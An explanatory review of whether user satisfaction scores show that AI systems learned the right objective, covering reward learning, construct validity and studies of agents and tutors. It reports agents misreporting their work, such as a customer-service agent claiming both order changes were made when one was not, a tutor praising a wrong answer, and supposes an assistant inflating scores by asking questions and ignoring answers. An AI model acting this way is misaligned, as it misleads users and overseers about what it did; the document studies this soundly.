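# Whether User Satisfaction Scores Can Validate That a System Learned the Right Objective

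## What is a learned objective, and what does a satisfaction score record?

Many AI systems, such as film recommenders, household robots and chat assistants, have to work out what a user wants without being given a full statement of it. They collect evidence from the user's answers, choices and ratings, then act on their best guess. Developers commonly check the guess by asking the user afterwards how satisfied they were. This check is easy to run, and it relies on the person whose wishes the system is trying to learn. It is harder to tell whether a high score is good evidence that the system guessed right, because people can be pleased with a system for reasons that have little to do with what it has learned about them.

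An *objective* is what a person wants from a system, written as a rule that gives better outcomes higher scores. A *learned objective* is the rule a system infers from a person's answers, choices or ratings, and acts on. *Fit* is how closely the learned objective matches the person's own, including in situations that have not come up yet. A *satisfaction score* is a rating the user gives after an interaction, such as a number from 1 to 7 or a thumbs up.

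### How a system infers a scoring rule

The methods come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Somebody has to supply the reward function, the rule that assigns the reward, and it is easy to get wrong when writing it by hand. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, describe engineers who keep adjusting the function until the program's behaviour looks acceptable, and can end up with one that does not match the task they intended.

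Reward learning replaces the handwritten rule with an inferred one. The person may demonstrate the task, correct an attempt at it, compare two attempts or rate one; *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) models six kinds of feedback. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that a single formula covers many of them. They treat whatever the person does as a choice *c* from a set of options, and assume that better options are exponentially more likely to win:

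P(*c*) = exp(β · r(*c*)) / Σ exp(β · r(*c*′))

Here r(*c*) is the reward of the outcome the choice stands for, the sum runs over all the options, and β measures how reliably the person picks the best one. When β = 0 the choice is random, and when β is large the person almost always picks the option with the highest reward. To infer the reward function from the person's choices, the system starts with a prior belief over possible reward functions. After each choice it applies Bayes' rule, raising its belief in the functions that made that choice likely and lowering its belief in the others.

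Take an invented assistant that finds flats to rent. Its user, a tenant, cares about quiet, a short commute and light, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results is a common way to write a reward function, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses the same form. After some questions and ratings the assistant has settled on 0.1 for quiet, 0.3 for commute and 0.6 for light. It has the commute right and the other two the wrong way round. In the flats it has shown so far, though, the quiet ones were also the bright ones. With every feature marked out of 10, the scores come out like this:

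| Flat | Quiet | Commute | Light | Tenant's own score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mill Street, top floor | 9 | 6 | 9 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Park Road, attic | 7 | 3 | 7 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| High Street, ground floor | 4 | 8 | 4 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The last two columns match exactly because both rules reduce to 0.7 times quiet plus 0.3 times commute whenever quiet and light have the same mark. The assistant recommends Mill Street, and the delighted tenant gives a satisfaction score of 7 out of 7.

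More feedback on flats like these would not expose the error. With β at 1, the formula gives a 95 per cent chance that the tenant prefers Mill Street to High Street under either set of weights. A preference for Mill Street therefore leaves the odds between the two sets unchanged, and which set the assistant ends up with depends on its starting assumptions.

Jeon and colleagues describe a simpler case of the same problem. A robot crosses a grid with a rug in it, and its reward has three weights, for avoiding the rug, for not getting dirty and for reaching the goal. A person compares two paths that both end at the goal. The person's answer rules out every reward function that favours going on the rug, but it gives no information about the weight on reaching the goal, because both paths reach it.

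Kharyal and colleagues generalise this point to ratings by defining the set of all reward functions that rank the rated behaviours in the same order as the person's ratings. They prove that, if the ratings contain no noise and the person's true reward function is among the candidates, the solutions to their training problem are exactly this set. No other training method could narrow the set without further assumptions. Both weightings of the flats belong to it, and they differ only on flats that are quiet and dark, or bright and noisy.

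Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the idea to chat assistants. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between pairs of answers and use them to train a reward model, usually a language model altered to output one number for each answer. Finally, the assistant generates answers, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the assistant towards answers that score well. The usual reward model follows the Bradley-Terry rule, which is the formula above with only two options. The chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores. Adding ten points to every answer's score would not change these chances, so the scores provide no absolute standard of "good enough". Lambert also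 points out that such a model at best compresses many dimensions of preference into a single scale. Since professional workforces supply most of the preferences used to train popular assistants, the learned objective reflects a pool of annotators rather than the person using the product.

### The objective, the learned objective and the session

Papers on reward learning use separate symbols for things that people often group together as "what the system learned". *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) uses r for the true reward function, r̂ for the learned approximation and π for the policy, the rule by which the system picks its actions. Analytics India Magazine reported that researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, made a similar division into the "wishes", the "blueprint" and the "behaviour". In a simulation, researchers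 can choose r, hide it during learning and then use it to evaluate the result, but nobody can do this with a real tenant.

In a session, the tenant sees only the system's behaviour, which can be good even when the learned objective is wrong, as with the flats. An assistant with exactly the tenant's weights will also disappoint in a week when no quiet flats are on the market, or when its listings are out of date. A satisfaction score is therefore only indirect evidence about the learned objective, because it depends on what the system happened to do that day.

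Inferring a person's objective from their choices also requires a theory of what people respond to when they choose. Knox and colleagues note that most earlier work assumed that a person comparing two short clips of behaviour prefers the one with more total reward within the clip. They give an example where this looks wrong. In the first clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the second, a car escapes the wall with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because the scrape lowers the second clip's total, while the crash falls outside the first clip. Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would still prefer the second. They proposed that preferences follow regret, meaning how far each clip departs from the best available decisions. In a grid-world task, the regret model predicted human preferences better, and the reward functions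 it produced led to behaviour that suited people better. Both models used the same human choices, so the learned objective depended partly on the analysts' view of what a choice expresses.

### The forms of satisfaction score

Designers of interactive systems have long treated success and satisfaction as separate. The international standard *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (ISO, 2018) defines usability by three outcomes: effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. Effectiveness is the accuracy and completeness with which users reach their goals, while satisfaction covers their physical, cognitive and emotional responses.

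The form most familiar from research is the Likert item, a statement or question with a row of ordered answers, such as "The assistant understood what I was looking for", rated from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 7 for "strongly agree". Researchers usually put these items at the end of a session. In a live product, users can give a single answer a thumbs up or down, and the company hears only from the people who click. In a pairwise choice, a person sees two answers and picks one. Annotators do this while a model is in training, ordinary users do it when a product shows them two versions of a reply, and visitors to the public site Arena do it to compare models. As Lambert explains, the company may use these choices for training or keep them for evaluation, depending on the application. Pairwise choices can also use a Likert scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", although developers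 often reduce the answer to a win or loss before training.

Comparisons and ratings record different information. A comparison is purely relative. Kharyal and colleagues observe that a person who faces two bad options can call them equal but cannot call them bad. If a tenant preferred the flat-finding assistant to another, that would not show whether either was any good. A rating does allow an absolute verdict, but raters' standards change as they see better behaviour, so Kharyal and colleagues let their rating categories change during training. A tenant who gives a 7 in the first week, before learning what the market offers, may mean something different by a 7 in the fourth.

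Ratings also reflect features that nobody asked about. Lambert lists several that affect preference data, including an answer's opening words, length and formatting. Users may also think a model is less intelligent if it replies too fast. The tenant's weights include none of these features.

### Construct validity

Psychologists faced the same difficulty with personality tests. Nobody can observe anxiety directly, so it is hard to show that an anxiety test measures it. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure captures what it is named after. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, developed the idea for cases where there is no accepted standard to check the test against. Fit is such a case, because the tenant's objective is not written down anywhere.

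Cronbach and Meehl's main example is an imaginary test X, whose scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together perfectly, and 0 means no linear relation.) The correlation needs no interpretation if X is used only to predict sweating. It does need one if someone offers it as proof that X measures proneness to anxiety, since X might instead measure academic ambition. Cronbach and Meehl therefore add further findings. X correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an established anxiety scale, and it has negligible correlations with social class and vocational aim. Both kinds of finding are needed, because the higher correlations support the anxiety interpretation and the negligible ones make the ambition interpretation hard to defend.

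Cronbach and Meehl wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." A satisfaction score might predict very well whether the tenant will use the assistant again, but that would not help establish the separate inference that the assistant has the tenant's weights right.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned the pattern into two requirements. Convergent validity means that independent methods of measuring the same thing agree. Discriminant validity means that a measure does not merely track something it should be distinct from. They reviewed published studies against both requirements and judged the evidence of validity to be probably poorer than most psychologists would have expected. In a study from 1934, schoolchildren rated one another on several traits and also took a word-association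 test meant to measure the same traits. Classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated .74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated only .13 with courtesy on the word test. The raters' general impression of a child seems to have affected their ratings more than the particular trait did, which psychologists call a halo effect.

User studies often ask several questions at the end of a session and report that the answers agree. Campbell and Fiske count agreement between very similar methods as reliability, and reserve validity for agreement between very different ones. If the tenant gives high marks to "I am satisfied", "It understood me" and "I would recommend it", the agreement shows only reliability, because the same person answered all three on the same form and in the same mood. A convergent test would compare the score with a different kind of measure, such as how well the assistant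 predicts choices by the tenant that it has never seen. A discriminant test would change how attentive the assistant seems without changing its learned weights, and check whether the score changes.

AI researchers have recently applied this way of thinking to their own tests. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that users care whether a model can do mathematics, not how it scores on a mathematics benchmark. *Position* (2025), which treats the evaluation of generative AI as a problem of social-science measurement, adds that a measure with adequate validity in one context may lack it in another. The flats show how that could happen. In the part of town the assistant has searched so far, quiet and light are correlated, so wrong weights need not lower the tenant's ratings. In a city where quiet and light vary independently, the same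 weights would soon produce bad recommendations, and the ratings would fall.

### The score as a weighted sum

Campbell and Fiske quote an earlier remark of Cronbach's, that a test score is a composite of effects from the content of the questions and effects from their form. The same thought, stretched to cover satisfaction, gives a simple model:

score = *a* · fit + *b* · perceived responsiveness + *c* · agreement + *d* · own effort + *e* · expectation or demand + noise

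Perceived responsiveness is the user's sense of being listened to, understood and taken into account. Agreement is how much the system sided with what the user already thought. Own effort is the work the user put into teaching or adjusting the system. Expectation is what the user hoped for beforehand. Demand is short for *demand characteristics*, the cues in a study that reveal to participants which answer the researcher hopes for. Noise is everything else, such as a headache or a slip of the finger.

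The model is an aid to thought. Its weights have no known values and surely differ between people and tasks, and its terms probably interact. For example, an assistant that has learned the right weights will tend to make people feel understood, so fit and responsiveness often rise together.

Anyone who uses satisfaction to validate a learned objective assumes that fit dominates the sum, but a large weight on fit does not guarantee this. If fit has a weight of 0.4, responsiveness and agreement 0.2 each, and effort and expectation 0.1 each, with every term running from 0 to 1, then an assistant with a fit of 0.9 and 0.5 on everything else scores 0.66. An assistant with a fit of only 0.4 also scores 0.66 if it reaches 0.9 on both responsiveness and agreement, 0.8 on effort and 0.6 on expectation. Fit dominates only if it accounts for most of the difference between scores, which depends on how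 widely each term varies as well as on its weight.

Cronbach and Meehl show how to put rough limits on the share of variation in satisfaction scores that is due to fit. Suppose a study finds that satisfaction correlates .50 with perceived responsiveness, which the researchers have varied separately from fit. Squaring .50 gives .25, so 25 per cent of the reliable variation in scores cannot be due to fit. If satisfaction also correlates .40 with how well the system predicts users' choices, squaring that gives 16 per cent as a tentative lower bound for fit. Fit's share would then be between 16 and 75 per cent, which is too wide a range to tell whether fit accounts for most of the variation.

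With enough data, researchers can estimate the parts of a similar sum. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) splits ratings of hateful comments into four additive parts: how hateful the comment is, how demanding the question is, how severe the rater is, and how hard each step on the answer scale is to reach. This was possible because the data cover 50,070 comments and 11,143 human annotators, many of whom rated some of the same comments on the same ten questions. One tenant who rates one assistant once provides no such overlap, so the parts of that 7 cannot be separated.

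Even if every term except fit were zero, users could still respond only to the fit they have seen. The assistant's rule and the tenant's own have produced the same number for every flat so far, so the 7 is a fair rating of what the assistant has done, even though the assistant's weights for quiet and light are the wrong way round.

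## Why are satisfaction scores used as evidence, and how closely do they follow measured success?

### The case for asking the user

Developers can only partly know what a person wants from a system. Only the tenant knows whether a quieter street is worth ten more minutes on the train, so if the tenant says a recommended flat is wrong, the developers have little basis for insisting it is right. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2023), in *Understanding and Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Recommender Systems*, make this case for assistants that recommend films in conversation. Developers could instead use relevance metrics, which score recommendations against judgements that assessors made in advance, but the paper notes that these often correlate poorly with users' experience of the system.

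The same system can also serve two people differently. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations between real people and nine language models, about half on mathematics problems and half on writing a document. In 34 cases, two people happened to work on the same mathematics problem with the same model, and in 35 per cent of those pairs one person reached the right answer and the other a wrong one. A benchmark that gives the model a single mark for that problem would miss the difference, whereas a user's rating at least concerns that user's own conversation.

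Low scores are stronger evidence than high ones. If the tenant has used the assistant for months and is still unhappy, it is hard to believe that the assistant has learned the right weights and can act on them. The market may have no quiet flats, but the developers still have a reason to investigate.

Satisfaction scores are also cheaper to collect than independent checks, which usually have to be built for each task, sometimes by experts. One question with seven possible answers works for a film recommender, a car and a chat assistant, and a company can use it to compare last month's version with this month's.

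Some evaluation methods go further and make satisfaction the standard that everything else has to predict. Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment*, use one of these, a framework from 1997 called PARADISE. It starts from the premise that the main aim of a dialogue system is to maximise user satisfaction, and it scores a system as follows:

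performance = α · N(κ) − Σ *w*ᵢ · N(*c*ᵢ)

Here κ is task success, each *c*ᵢ is a cost such as the number of turns or the time taken, and N puts them on a common scale. Analysts fit the weights α and *w*ᵢ to users' satisfaction scores. Task success therefore gets weight only to the extent that it helps predict satisfaction, so the framework cannot be used to test whether satisfaction is a good guide to success.

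The privacy argument is a good reason to treat the tenant as the authority on what the tenant wants, but not on what the assistant did, such as whether it searched every listing, or on the weights it will apply next month.

### Two studies that collected ratings

Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, show how researchers use ratings alongside other measures. They built a simulated car that learns a person's driving preferences as it drives. The car prompts the person to choose between two actions, such as slowing down and changing lane, only when it predicts that the answer will improve its driving by more than a set amount. It learns from the answers in the same way as the flat-finding assistant.

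Twenty-two people tried this method and two simpler ones, without knowing which was which. The "uncertainty" method asked questions when the car was unsure how good its best action was, and the "random" method asked at random moments. Before driving, each person stated a preferred speed and lane, and which of the two mattered more. Afterwards they rated five statements from 1 to 7. Two of the statements concerned the driving itself:

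| Method | Car adapted to my preferences | Car drove the way I wanted | Gap from preferred speed | Time in preferred lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected improvement | 5.32 | 5.36 | 7.9% | 56% |
| Uncertainty | 5.05 | 4.73 | 14.7% | 51% |
| Random | 4.23 | 4.32 | 11.3% | 47% |

The new method came first on every measure, and the three methods ranked in the same order on ratings as on lane-keeping. But people rated the uncertainty method above the random one even though its cars missed the preferred speed by more. This mismatch could be due to chance, since the standard errors on the two speed figures are 2.2 and 1.6 points, and the speed figures include only participants who cared more about speed than lane.

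The top two rows offer a more informative comparison. The uncertainty method missed the preferred speed by almost twice as much as the new method, and on average 8.5 of its 10.3 questions repeated the previous one. Yet people thought it had adapted to them nearly as well. Ratings of the two methods differed statistically significantly on only one of the five statements, the one about asking at important moments. The ratings alone would have given Myers and colleagues much weaker grounds for preferring their own method.

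In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) wanted to turn many people's values into an objective for training language models, and had no stated speed or lane to check it against. A chatbot asked 500 Americans what a model should consider when it answers a difficult question, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. The chatbot condensed each person's answers into a "values card", which the person could edit until satisfied. Participants then read stories about people who moved from one value to another, and said whether those people had become wiser. Where most participants agreed that they had, the researchers linked the two values, producing a "moral graph" of 85 values and 100 links.

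Klingefjord and colleagues found that 89.1 per cent of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89 per cent thought the final graph was fair even if their own value had not come out as the wisest. One of their aims was for the graph to be legitimate, meaning that the people it affects recognise and endorse its values. The answers are direct evidence on that aim, because the obvious way to find out whether people endorse the values is to ask them.

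The answers are weaker evidence that the cards captured what people care about. Participants had just edited and approved the cards after an interview to draw them out, so a high figure was likely even if the cards poorly predicted what they would want in another situation. The study also tested the cards with choices instead of ratings. Participants saw cards written for their own question mixed with cards written for the other two, and picked those that would be wise to apply. They picked the two sorts almost equally often, 38.2 and 38.3 per cent of the time, which Klingefjord and colleagues take as a sign that the cards carry over to new situations. But the software had selected cards that resembled the participant's own. The test also measured whether cards in general seemed applicable elsewhere, not whether a person's card predicts their later choices.

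### Customer service with a checkable result

Software can check whether a customer service agent actually changed an order. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) uses this kind of check to compare satisfaction with success. Most of its conversations come from τ²-bench, a test in which one language model plays a customer with a fixed request and another, the agent, handles the request with access to a shop's or an airline's database. When the conversation ends, the software compares the database with the result the task required.

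Three annotators read 150 of these conversations and rated them from 1 to 7, without knowing which had succeeded or which version of the agent had taken part. They agreed with one another well. Counting an average of 5 or more as satisfied, the results were:

| Panel rating | Failed | Succeeded | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 23 | 17 | 57.5% |
| Below 5 | 63 | 47 | 57.3% |
| All conversations | 86 | 64 | 57.3% |

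Of the conversations that satisfied the panel, 57.5 per cent failed, compared with a base rate of 57.3 per cent across all conversations in the set. Knowing that the panel liked a conversation therefore barely changes the estimated chance that it failed. The comparison with the base rate matters because, if 90 per cent of all conversations had failed, a failure rate of 57.5 per cent among the satisfying ones would make satisfaction a useful sign of success.

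The panel gave high ratings to 26.7 per cent of the failed conversations and 26.6 per cent of the successful ones. Since a high rating was almost equally likely in both cases, by Bayes' rule it barely changes the odds that a conversation succeeded. Similarly, the tenant's preference for Mill Street did not change the odds between the two sets of weights.

The 57.5 per cent comes from only forty satisfying conversations, so it has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, and a modest link between satisfaction and success is still possible. The full range of ratings makes such a link less likely. Across all 150 conversations, the rank correlation between satisfaction and success was −0.147, which is slightly negative and not clearly different from zero. The annotators also rated respect, clarity, helpfulness and whether they would return, and none of these correlated with success by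 more than 0.17 in either direction. The five ratings correlated strongly with one another, but Campbell and Fiske counted that kind of agreement as reliability, not validity.

In one of the failures, a customer asked the agent to change all his pending T-shirt orders to a purple, small, v-neck version. The agent confirmed his identity, listed the options and reported that it had made both changes. The customer left content, and the panel gave the conversation 5.5. But one pending order had not changed, and nobody could have known that from the messages. A real customer would have found out when the parcel arrived, and might have given a different rating.

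### A judge with a different question

Bodhwani and colleagues also tested the automated judges that companies use to choose between agents. They prompted Claude Opus 4.8 to assess each conversation as an operations supervisor would, giving most weight to whether the agent had followed policy and resolved the task. The model received the customer's goal and a record of what the agent had done in the database. In a larger set of about 3,700 conversations, 40.2 per cent failed, compared with 20.0 per cent of those the judge approved.

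The set covered 25 agents built from 13 models, with all but one model run at two settings. Bodhwani and colleagues ranked the agents by the judge's average score and by their real success rate, and the two rankings correlated at 0.94. This is much better than the judge's record on single conversations would suggest, for two reasons. Each average covered roughly 150 conversations, so many individual errors cancelled out. The agents' success rates also ranged from 28 to 87 per cent, and a rough measure is enough to separate agents that far apart. Among pairs of agents whose success rates were within ten points of each other, the judge scored the worse one higher 31 per cent of the time.

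For comparison, the researchers prompted a model to act as an ordinary shopper and say how the conversation felt, showing it only the messages a customer would see. Of the conversations this judge found satisfying, 32.7 per cent failed, a small improvement on the 40.2 per cent overall. Across its whole range, the score separated successes from failures no better than chance. The shopper and the supervisor were asked different questions and saw different information, so we cannot tell from this experiment which difference made the supervisor better.

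Even the shopper's scores were still of some use when averaged over many conversations. When two agents had clearly different success rates, the averages favoured the worse one only about 10 per cent of the time, probably because stronger models both write more pleasantly and complete more tasks. A company could therefore use average satisfaction to tell a very weak agent from a very strong one, but it might still not know which customers had got what they asked for. The average also depends on who the customers are. Anxious and sceptical simulated customers had the same success rate, 38 per cent, but their satisfaction differed by 1.2 points out of 7.

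### Whether the panel was a fair test

The annotators had no stake in the outcome of the conversations they read, and the customers in those conversations were language models. A more serious problem is that their instructions told them to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics", and explained that an agent can feel great without solving the problem. It is therefore unsurprising that the ratings did not follow the outcome. Product surveys with only the question "How satisfied are you?" don't include that instruction.

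The conversations were also unusual, because the panel rated twelve versions of one agent and Bodhwani and colleagues had deliberately crippled four of them through their settings. Three had such a tight limit on reply length that their messages broke off midway. Their average ratings were between 2.7 and 3.1, below those of all eight working versions. The fourth wrote complete and helpful messages but had to stop after six steps, before it could finish the job. It never succeeded, yet its average rating was 4.6, almost the highest of the twelve. So the annotators marked down failures only when the failure showed in the text.

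Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, removed one of these weaknesses by having people play the customer themselves. The 451 participants worked through 165 tasks from τ-bench, the forerunner of τ²-bench, three times over, then filled in a survey about the agent. Their answers to all eight questions, including those about overall performance and willingness to use the agent again, were nearly the same whether the software recorded a success or a failure.

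Participants also judged whether the agent had completed the task. They judged 70.6 per cent of the failures recorded by the software to be successes, and a third of the recorded successes to be failures or only partial successes. The association between their judgements and the software's was 0.168, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

The people were not necessarily wrong when they disagreed with the software. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), another study of the same benchmark, reports that the software records a success only if the final database is identical to a single correct version and the agent's messages contain certain pieces of text. It therefore records a failure when a customer happily accepts a different but reasonable solution. When company policy forbids a request and the agent correctly refuses it, the software usually records a success, but the customer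 doesn't get what they asked for. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge known faults in the benchmark's tasks and scoring. Some of the disagreement must come from these differences over what counts as success, but their figures do not show how much. The participants were also following written roles rather than pursuing something they needed.

### Students, patients and programmers

Mathematics problems have answers that can be checked, so there is little dispute about what counts as success. In the tutoring half of SimulatorArena, people chose a problem, worked on it with a language model, submitted an answer and rated the model from 1 to 10. Bodhwani and colleagues examined 50 of these conversations. Users rated 31 of them 8 or higher, but 12 of those 31 (38.7 per cent) ended with a wrong answer.

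Bodhwani and colleagues compare this figure with a limit of 20 per cent, the most they would accept from a good measure, but the base rate is again the better comparison. Dou and colleagues' results for each model imply that about 34 per cent of all 427 tutoring conversations ended with a wrong answer. The sample of 31 highly rated conversations therefore gives no evidence that they were more likely than others to end correctly. In one of them, the student had to find the total number of passes when eleven players each pass a ball to every other player three times. The tutor worked out that each player makes 30 passes, for a total of 330, but then said the answer was 165 and congratulated the student, who rated the conversation 10 out of 10.

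These were real users rating their own sessions, with no instruction to ignore the result, but they did not know the correct answer. Someone who needs a tutor for a problem often cannot tell whether the tutor has solved it, and praise for a wrong answer may have raised the rating further.

The averages for whole models were not much more reliable. Users gave Llama 3.1 70B an average score of 8.2 and reached the right answer 64 per cent of the time, but they gave Phi-3 medium 5.7 and were right 79 per cent of the time. Part of this mismatch may be because users chose their own problems, so the models were not all tested on the same ones.

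People also find it hard to judge their own understanding. In *RELAY*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 50 people without medical training six summaries of health research. Three were standard summaries written by experts. For the other three, each reader first asked a chatbot questions, and the chatbot then wrote a summary tailored to that reader. After each summary, readers answered comprehension questions selected by medical annotators and rated the summary on nine qualities, including how well it explained unfamiliar ideas.

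Average comprehension rose from 9.03 to 9.83 with the personalised summaries, and ratings improved on all nine qualities. But readers who gave higher ratings did not tend to understand more, as the correlations between ratings and comprehension were all within 0.08 of zero.

These two results are compatible. People differ in how generously they rate, and those differences can hide a link between a reader's rating and their understanding. When the same 50 people rate both kinds of summary, those differences cancel out. But the ratings and the comprehension scores could also have risen for separate reasons, for example if readers enjoyed the chat and learned from the shorter or clearer text. Chan and colleagues always gave the expert summaries first, so practice may have helped as well. Many readers also got every question right on the personalised summaries, which left less variation in comprehension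 scores for the ratings to correlate with.

Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues studied people with more relevant expertise. They asked programmers to use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, to check whether a hospital records system met requirements drawn from US health privacy law. One requirement was to protect the integrity of patients' records, which no simple test of the code can verify. For each requirement, Copilot had to state how far the system met it, explain why and point to the relevant code. Two experts had already worked out the right answers.

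Removing low-quality responses left 34 conversations. The programmers rated each of the three parts of the assistant's answers at about 3.3 out of 4, where 3 meant "agree". Measured against the experts' answers, the assistant scored 0.38 out of 1 for its verdicts, 0.20 for the code it pointed to, and 0.52 for its reasons. The score for reasons is only a rough guide to whether the reasoning was sound, because it measures how similar the wording was to the experts'. The code locations had the lowest accuracy but a slightly higher rating than the other two parts.

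In one case, the requirement concerned procedures for creating passwords. The assistant pointed to a file that handles resetting them, and the participant strongly agreed. The file name looked right, and discovering that it was the wrong file would have taken some reading.

Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues then used PARADISE to look for what did predict satisfaction. They started with 21 possible predictors in 32 conversations and repeatedly removed the least useful one until three were left. Satisfaction was higher when the assistant's replies were shorter, when fewer turns were used to supply information, and when the assistant took the initiative. Task success was the last predictor removed, with a *p*-value of .134, above the usual threshold of .05. The researchers conclude that being right did not predict satisfaction, but 32 conversations are too few to establish that, because a moderate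 effect could easily miss the threshold in so small a sample. The gap between the ratings and the experts' answers is the stronger evidence.

### When ratings do follow success

Siro and colleagues found a much closer connection. They asked outside annotators to judge the user's satisfaction and several other aspects of 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. For single replies, satisfaction correlated .61 with how relevant the recommendation was. For whole conversations, it correlated .60 with whether the task was completed and .62 with whether the recommendation had interested the user in a new film.

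The same annotators rated both satisfaction and success, so a halo effect like the one in the schoolchildren's ratings may account for part of the correlation. Nobody checked whether the person who received the recommendation enjoyed the film. The figures do show that annotators considered success when they judged satisfaction, a practice that the instructions to Bodhwani and colleagues' panel had discouraged.

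The driving study has better evidence, since software measured the speed and the lane. Its users, like those in the film study, could see whether they got what they wanted, whether that was driving at 28 metres per second in the left lane or being recommended a comedy. This probably matters. In the studies where ratings did not follow success, the rater could not easily check the result, because it lay in a shop's database, in the solution to a problem the student could not solve, or in a large body of code. The two groups of studies differ in many other ways, and nobody has varied only the visibility of the result while keeping the task the same. But the crippled agents come close to such a test. The panel marked them down when their messages broke off, but not when the messages read well and only the work was missing.

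A defender of satisfaction scores could object that most of these experiments are irrelevant. Changing an order or solving a problem has a right answer that does not depend on the user's taste, so the agent had no private objective to learn. The case for asking users is strongest when their wishes are private, because a database or an answer key cannot replace asking them.

That is a fair objection to using these results as a direct measure of fit. But a high score still does not show that a system learned the correct objective, because a learned objective is harder to see than a changed order. The customer with the T-shirts could have looked up his orders, but the tenant cannot look up the assistant's weights and can only judge them by the flats it recommends. Of the experiments described here, only the driving study compared ratings with how well a system served preferences that each person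 had stated beforehand. It had 22 participants and three methods, and even that study measured how the car drove, not the preferences it had inferred.

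## Do people rate a system higher because they feel heard?

### The voice effect

In the driving study, the car that mostly repeated its previous question got nearly the same marks for adapting to the driver as the car that chose its questions well. People may simply like being asked. Psychologists have studied this possibility in research on *procedural justice*, the fairness of how a decision is made rather than of its result. They find that people judge a procedure to be fairer when they have had a chance to state their opinion, which they call the voice effect.

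There are two main explanations for why people rate a system higher when they feel heard. They may value a say because it could get them a better result, or because being invited to speak shows respect, which is worth having even if their input changes nothing. The two are hard to separate in ordinary life because speaking up usually brings both some influence and some respect.

Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, separated the effect of being heard from the effect of influencing the decision by varying when people could speak. An experimenter set 179 students a goal for a piece of work. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter fixed the goal, some could comment only afterwards, when it was too late to change it, and the rest had no say. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, followed by those who spoke afterwards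 and then those who had no say.

Students who spoke only after the experimenter had fixed the goal still gave higher ratings than students who did not speak. Their comments could not have improved the goal, so that cannot be why they thought the procedure fairer. Speaking in time raised the ratings further, so influence mattered too. Lind and colleagues also found that the students' sense of control explained part of the voice effect but not all of it, so each explanation seems to be partly right.

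A supporter of the first explanation could reply that people use a procedure to predict how they will be treated later. Someone who listens now, even too late to help, may listen in time on a later occasion. That motive is probably weak in a short experiment, but it could be strong for a tenant who expects to use an assistant for months.

If people respond to machines in the same way, the flat-finding assistant could raise its satisfaction score by asking the tenant questions and ignoring the answers. But a fairness rating is not a satisfaction score, and the wording of the satisfaction question may matter a good deal. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, summarise earlier findings that the fairness of an outcome has more influence on people's satisfaction with the result, while the fairness of the procedure has more influence on how they judge the institution behind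 it. A friendly round of questions is therefore more likely to affect answers to "How satisfied are you with the assistant?", which is closer to a judgement of an institution, than answers to "How satisfied are you with the flat?", which is about a result.

### Sliders that do nothing

In many products, the closest thing users have to a voice is a control setting, such as a button for seeing fewer posts of a certain kind. Users can rarely check whether it works. In *The illusion of control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) gave people a social media feed with working controls, controls that did not work, or no controls. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When the feed did not do what they expected, they often blamed themselves, even if the control was behaving at random, and users who blame themselves have little reason to give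 the system a lower rating.

The effect was large, about one point on a 7-point scale for a slider that was supposed to set how popular the posts should be but in fact shuffled them. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, looked for it again in a much bigger experiment, in which 762 people from a representative US panel browsed a Twitter feed for a minute. The researchers also tested four reasons why a useless slider might please people:

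| Possible reason | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People expect the slider to improve the feed | Compare people who used a slider with people who did not | Users felt slightly more in control and slightly more satisfied |
| People enjoy clicking things | A button that only swapped the first two threads | No meaningful rise in satisfaction |
| People like having the option | People who had a slider but left it alone | No meaningful rise |
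| Shuffling brings up more interesting posts | A shuffled feed with no slider | No meaningful rise |

This time the effect almost disappeared. The largest difference between any two groups was about 0.13 points on a 7-point scale, between people with a working slider and people with a shuffled feed and no slider. Only 28 per cent of the people with the useless slider touched it. Using it raised the estimated chance of feeling in control from 8 to 12 per cent. But people chose whether to use the slider, so those who did may have differed from the others in ways that the statistical adjustments missed.

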